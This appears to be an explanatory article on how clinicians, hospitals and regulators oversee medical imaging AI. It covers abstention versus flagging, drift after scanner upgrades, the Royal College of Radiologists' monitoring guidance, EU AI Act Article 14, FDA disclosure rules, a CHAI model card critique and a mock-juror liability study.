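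When the tool gave an answer, a nurse could tell a patient with a positive result at once and arrange a faster referral. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The tool caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with almost the same specificity. In total, 31.5% of patients were referred for suspected disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that the tool refused between 8% and 39% of images in this study. If that range reflects differences between clinics, patients' chances of an immediate result depended heavily on where they were screened.

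A tool can be highly accurate on the images it accepts while the programme misses patients whose images the tool refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 people have serious eye disease, and that the tool refuses 200 photographs, 30 of them from people with the disease. If it catches 64 of the other 70, its sensitivity on the images it accepts is 91%. If everyone whose image it refused sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, the programme finds 94 of the 100 cases. If only half of them see the specialist, the programme finds about 79, but the tool's reported sensitivity is still 91%.

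### When abstaining is safer than a flag

A flag still lets the clinician use a doubtful answer, which helps if the answer is usually right but is dangerous if it is usually wrong. Abstaining therefore suits inputs that produce nearly worthless output, such as a photograph of a face sent to a skin model. Among the scans from machines unfamiliar to the Moorfields system, errors on the second maker's scans were frequent enough to justify withholding the output, by some of the estimates above. Errors on the third maker's scans were not, so a warning would suit those scans better.

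When a model abstains, someone must also be able to make the decision with the information at hand. A radiologist with the scan open can do this in minutes. In the English studies that Retinal Physician describes, human graders checked every image the software had marked as positive, and they could also check a photograph the software refused to grade without the patient noticing. In the Thai clinics, each refusal meant a second appointment under the original rule.

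A missing answer can mislead clinicians. In the Royal College's example, a radiographer assumed that an AI tool would prioritise a child's head scan, but the tool had not assessed it. A blank result can lead to the same mistake, so an abstaining model should at least state that nobody has yet checked for the disease. The clinicians in Jabbour's study received a similar message and still undertreated, which suggests that wording alone may not be enough. Where missing a disease is the greater danger, the software could require clinicians to decide each deferred question before closing the case. None of these experiments tested such a step.

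Models abstain most often for the patients and clinics least like those in their training data. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, examine suppression as a remedy for predictions that are less accurate for some groups. Suppression can protect those patients from bad advice, but it also means that unaided clinicians assess them more often than other patients. Dark-skinned patients, whose diseases many doctors also recognise less well, may lose more than they gain unless the hospital adds a specialist's review.

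A hospital can count abstentions without waiting for a diagnosis, unlike wrong answers, so it can compare their rate every week between clinics, cameras and patient groups. A sudden rise at one site may come from a new camera or a failing lamp, and fixing the problem would spare patients the trip that an abstention might require.

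## What guidance, law and liability ask of the clinician

Weekly counts of abstentions or alerts are useful only if someone in the hospital is responsible for keeping them. In its March 2026 guidance for British hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists asks each department to put one person in charge of monitoring its AI tools and reporting to the clinical director. The individual radiologist mainly has to know a tool's limits and recognise when to override it. European and American regulators also place most of the duties on makers and hospitals. But in a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, jurors may judge only the radiologist.

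### The College's monitoring plan

The plan starts with an inventory. Since October 2024, British radiation regulations have required hospitals to list the software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The list must give each product's name, company and current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and that version. The College suggests adding AI tools for other kinds of image.

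This inventory would not have explained the jump in recalls in Grampian, where the scanner software changed and the AI did not. A year is also too imprecise, because the upgrade reached different units at different times. A hospital would need exact dates and the version of each scanner's software. The College partly addresses this by advising departments to compare the AI's performance across scanners and to watch it especially closely after any upgrade.

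Departments should also watch for changes in their patients, referral routes and disease frequency, and track how often the AI and the human readers disagree. In the guidance's example, if disagreement with a tool for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the cases and monitor the tool more closely. With 100 cases in each audit, that rise could easily be due to chance, but with 500 it would almost certainly be real. The College leaves sample sizes and thresholds for action to each hospital.

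One of the suggested audits could make a tool look better as radiologists become more dependent on it. An expert reviews only the cases where the AI's findings differ from the radiologist's report, so a pneumothorax that both missed counts as a correct negative. In an invented example, the AI finds 80 of 100 cases. If radiologists find 15 of the other 20, the audit records 95 cases and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 84%. If they come to rely on the AI and find only five of the 20, the audit records 85 cases and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 94%. The College's advice to start the audit in shadow mode, when clinicians cannot see the AI's results, reduces this problem, as does its preference for pathology or the patient's final outcome as the standard of comparison.

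Under the guidance, a rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity may be a reason to suspend a tool while the hospital investigates. The guidance also recommends that staff report adverse incidents to the regulator independently of the vendor. An event that "almost caused" an injury counts, so a dangerous output that a radiologist overrode in time might be reportable. Such reports would give the hospital information that an unreported override does not.

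The College recommends that staff practise interpreting outputs and overriding wrong ones in a simulation or offline, away from patients. It does not cite a trial showing that this works. The practice cases should include many correct outputs, since a session made up of errors could teach people to reject everything. An instructor who knows the diagnoses can then measure how often staff accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones, which a hospital can rarely do in routine work.

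### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the ability to override a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rules on human oversight, lists what a maker must enable the people overseeing such a system to do:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
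- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The maker can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital to take. The article does not expressly require the system to detect unfamiliar inputs or warn about individual cases, so a maker could argue that good instructions and training are enough.

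The requirement about automation bias looks particularly weak, because people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The clinicians in Jabbour's abstention experiment had to confirm that they understood what a deferral meant, and they still left more patients untreated. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on makers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of a system and the context in which people use it. It also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A maker can show a regulator that its training covers automation bias far more easily than it can show that the training changes how busy radiologists act.

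Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date covers most AI-enabled medical devices. For systems already on the market by then, the rules apply only if their design changes significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

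When a hospital upgrades a scanner, it changes the images but not the AI's design. On a plain reading, an older AI product would therefore remain exempt from Article 14 even if this distribution shift made it unreliable.

The rules for devices may also change before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act that would have exempted them from most of its requirements. The Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But on 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove requirements that duplicate those in the device laws. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a report by the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, adds that members want the Commission to write tailored rules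 for AI devices. They also want hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, so some version of the duty seems likely to survive. The full Parliament is due to vote in mid-December and would then negotiate with the Council.

### What American regulators ask makers to disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advice on what users should learn about an AI device is mostly in draft form. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends telling users what data the developers used, which patients the data came from, what inputs the device accepts and where it may fail. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026), and the FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for lower-priority topics. Even the final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations. According to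 *AI as health care*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers are increasingly expected to test on representative populations and monitor for drift.

Users have somewhat firmer protection when the maker changes the AI itself. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, then make those changes without a new application if the device stays safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements. Such a plan might also provide a legal route for the automatic score correction that Roschewitz and colleagues tested. But a notice about a new version of the AI would not alert anyone to a hospital's own scanner upgrade.

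In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. In its paper, the agency raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Undetected shifts would then matter more, because problems that testing might have found before sale could first appear in patients. The FDA acknowledges that some users may not be able to identify incorrect outputs. It also considers monitoring both the device and the general-purpose model underneath it. For now, the paper sets no expectations for makers, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

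Decision-support software can fall outside FDA regulation if it does not analyse images and lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026. A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools, such as sepsis models, that medical-records companies supply with certified systems. From January 2025, it required those companies to show users the intended patients, uses to avoid, how the training data were selected, and the results of any testing elsewhere. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping this requirement, so a hospital would be safer requiring the same information in its contract than relying on the rule.

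### What a model card reveals about a mismatch

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. The College encourages vendors to provide one in the format promoted by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry and health-care group. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* (2024) is a draft example for an Aidoc product that checks CT scans for brain bleeds and notifies specialists of suspected cases.

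| Possible mismatch | Information on the card | What a clinician could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is a child | For adults aged 18 and over | The scan is outside the intended use |
| The scanner is new or has new software | No list of scanners or software versions | Nothing about this scanner |
| The patient belongs to an under-represented ethnic group | Race data unavailable for the test | The test cannot show whether accuracy differs |
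| The bleed is small or old | No results by size or age of bleed | The headline accuracy may not apply |
| The hospital's patients have changed | The company monitors for drift continuously | Someone is checking, but with no stated threshold or promise to warn users |

The card is most useful in a case like the College's paediatric example. A radiographer who had read a card like this would have had no reason to expect the tool to prioritise a child's scan. The same information could appear on the screen beside every scan, which would be more reliable than expecting staff to remember a document.

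The card is almost useless for questions about the scanner. Aidoc reports analysing performance by equipment manufacturer and slice thickness, but the card gives no results for either. It describes training, tuning and testing on more than 10,000 scans from 2015 to 2022, but the hospitals' names are confidential. A radiologist could not tell whether their scanner was among those that supplied the images, let alone whether a recent update mattered.

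The entry for known biases is "None", but "Not measured" would be more accurate because the developers had no data on race. The test showed no significant difference by age, gender or location, but it included only 220 scans from five American sites. Even if one group had 20 bleeds and the AI caught all of them, its true miss rate in that group could be as high as about 14%.

A clinician could also misread the headline accuracy figures. The card reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%, meaning the AI caught 100 of 104 bleeds and cleared 110 of 116 other scans. In that test, 94% of its positive results were right. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half would be right. The card doesn't give the share of positive results that were right or explain that it depends on how common bleeds are. Real performance can also differ,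 as it did between in-patients and out-patients in the trauma-centre study of an Aidoc detector.

The description of risks is also incomplete. It presents a missed bleed mainly as something that might take up the radiologist's time, but the danger for the patient is that an urgent scan waits in the queue. CHAI stresses that the example is still under review and is not an endorsement, so later cards may be better. But a model card is written before a hospital's scanner or patients change. A clinician can learn from it where a model was tested, but the hospital still has to find out whether today's scans are similar.

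### Who should be responsible for noticing

The card leaves clinicians responsible for viewing the full images. Supporters of this argue that the clinician knows the patient and must remain free to disagree. A doctor can consider evidence that the model does not use, such as an examination, a conversation or, like the readers in GEMINI, earlier scans. If a hospital required readers to follow the AI, that evidence could not change their decisions.

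Critics object that clinicians cannot see most shifts, so makers and hospitals should have the duty to find them. The Grampian upgrade and Jabbour's biased models largely support this view, because clinicians judging one case at a time have little chance of noticing either kind of fault. The maker knows the training data and the hospital has the records needed to compare hundreds of cases, so both have more information about a shift than the radiologist does.

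*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) turns this argument into three promises by the model's maker: that the model's probabilities are reliable, that it works for the groups it is meant to serve, and that it shows more uncertainty when its inputs change. The maker supplies the evidence and the hospital checks it. If performance departs materially from the level measured at deployment, the response can be to recalibrate the model, retrain it, exclude a group of patients or suspend its use.

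One proposed measure for the third promise is predictive entropy, which a hospital can calculate without waiting for diagnoses. For a yes-or-no question in which the model gives one answer a probability *p*, it is

*H* = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.69 and a prediction of 99% has an entropy of 0.06. A rise in average entropy suggests that the model's predictions have become less certain. But some models make more certain predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as the surgical-instrument model did when shown operations on pigs, so a hospital should investigate a fall in entropy as well as a rise.

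The timing of the checks is a larger weakness. Kelly proposes them once a year, after a model update, or when the patient population changes. A scanner upgrade would not trigger one, so the next annual check might have come months after the Grampian jump. Kelly also notes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so a maker and a hospital could disagree about whether anyone has broken a promise. The framework is a basis for buying and supervising AI, but it does not define legal liability.

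The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a clinician can be free to override one output without being the person who detects a shift. The harder disagreement is about how much freedom to override helps patients. Deferring to the AI in disputed cases would have helped the readers in the Singapore mammography study but would usually have been wrong for the children with brittle bones. A right to override is therefore most useful when someone also tells the clinician how the model has been performing on similar patients.

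### Mock jurors and the missed diagnosis

A radiologist who is free to override an AI may still fear being sued for doing so. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Just because you're paranoid doesn't mean they won't side with the plaintiff*, a preprint cited by the College. American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the share of participants who judged that the radiologist had not met the duty of care, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient.

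| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and half of its positive results are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct AI alert than for missing the same abnormality without AI. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was about 30% higher in relative terms. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist got little or no protection unless participants learned how rarely the AI missed anything. Information about false alarms helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but the smaller changes in the cancer case could have been due to chance.

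If radiologists expect jurors to react this way, they have a reason to accept alerts they would otherwise dismiss. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggested that fear of liability might explain some of the agreement with blood-clot alerts in their hospital data. After a shift like Grampian's, most of the additional alerts would be false, but each dismissal would still leave a record that a lawyer could use if the patient turned out to be ill. The pressure to accept alerts would then do harm by sending more healthy patients for unnecessary tests.

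If a shift instead made the model miss more disease, the AI would raise no alert in the cases it missed, so the radiologist would have no recorded disagreement to worry about. Nothing in the experiment suggests that jurors would judge a miss shared with the AI more harshly than an ordinary one, so liability would give the radiologist no extra reason to search a scan that the AI had cleared.

Error rates could reduce the pressure to accept false alerts, but only if they were current and local. If an upgrade tripled the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate on the model card would understate the case for dismissing them. A hospital that measured the new rate and told its radiologists would give them a better basis for their decisions and possibly a better defence. But that warning could also count against a radiologist who followed a doubtful output anyway, or against a hospital that knew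 about the shift and kept using the tool. The experiment did not test either situation.

Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts, though the direction of the effect is more believable. Every participant also knew that the patient had been ill. Court cases are similarly skewed, because radiologists are hardly ever sued for rightly dismissing false alarms. None of the stories involved a patient harmed because a radiologist accepted a false alarm, so it remains unknown whether jurors would punish too much deference to the AI as readily as a mistaken override.
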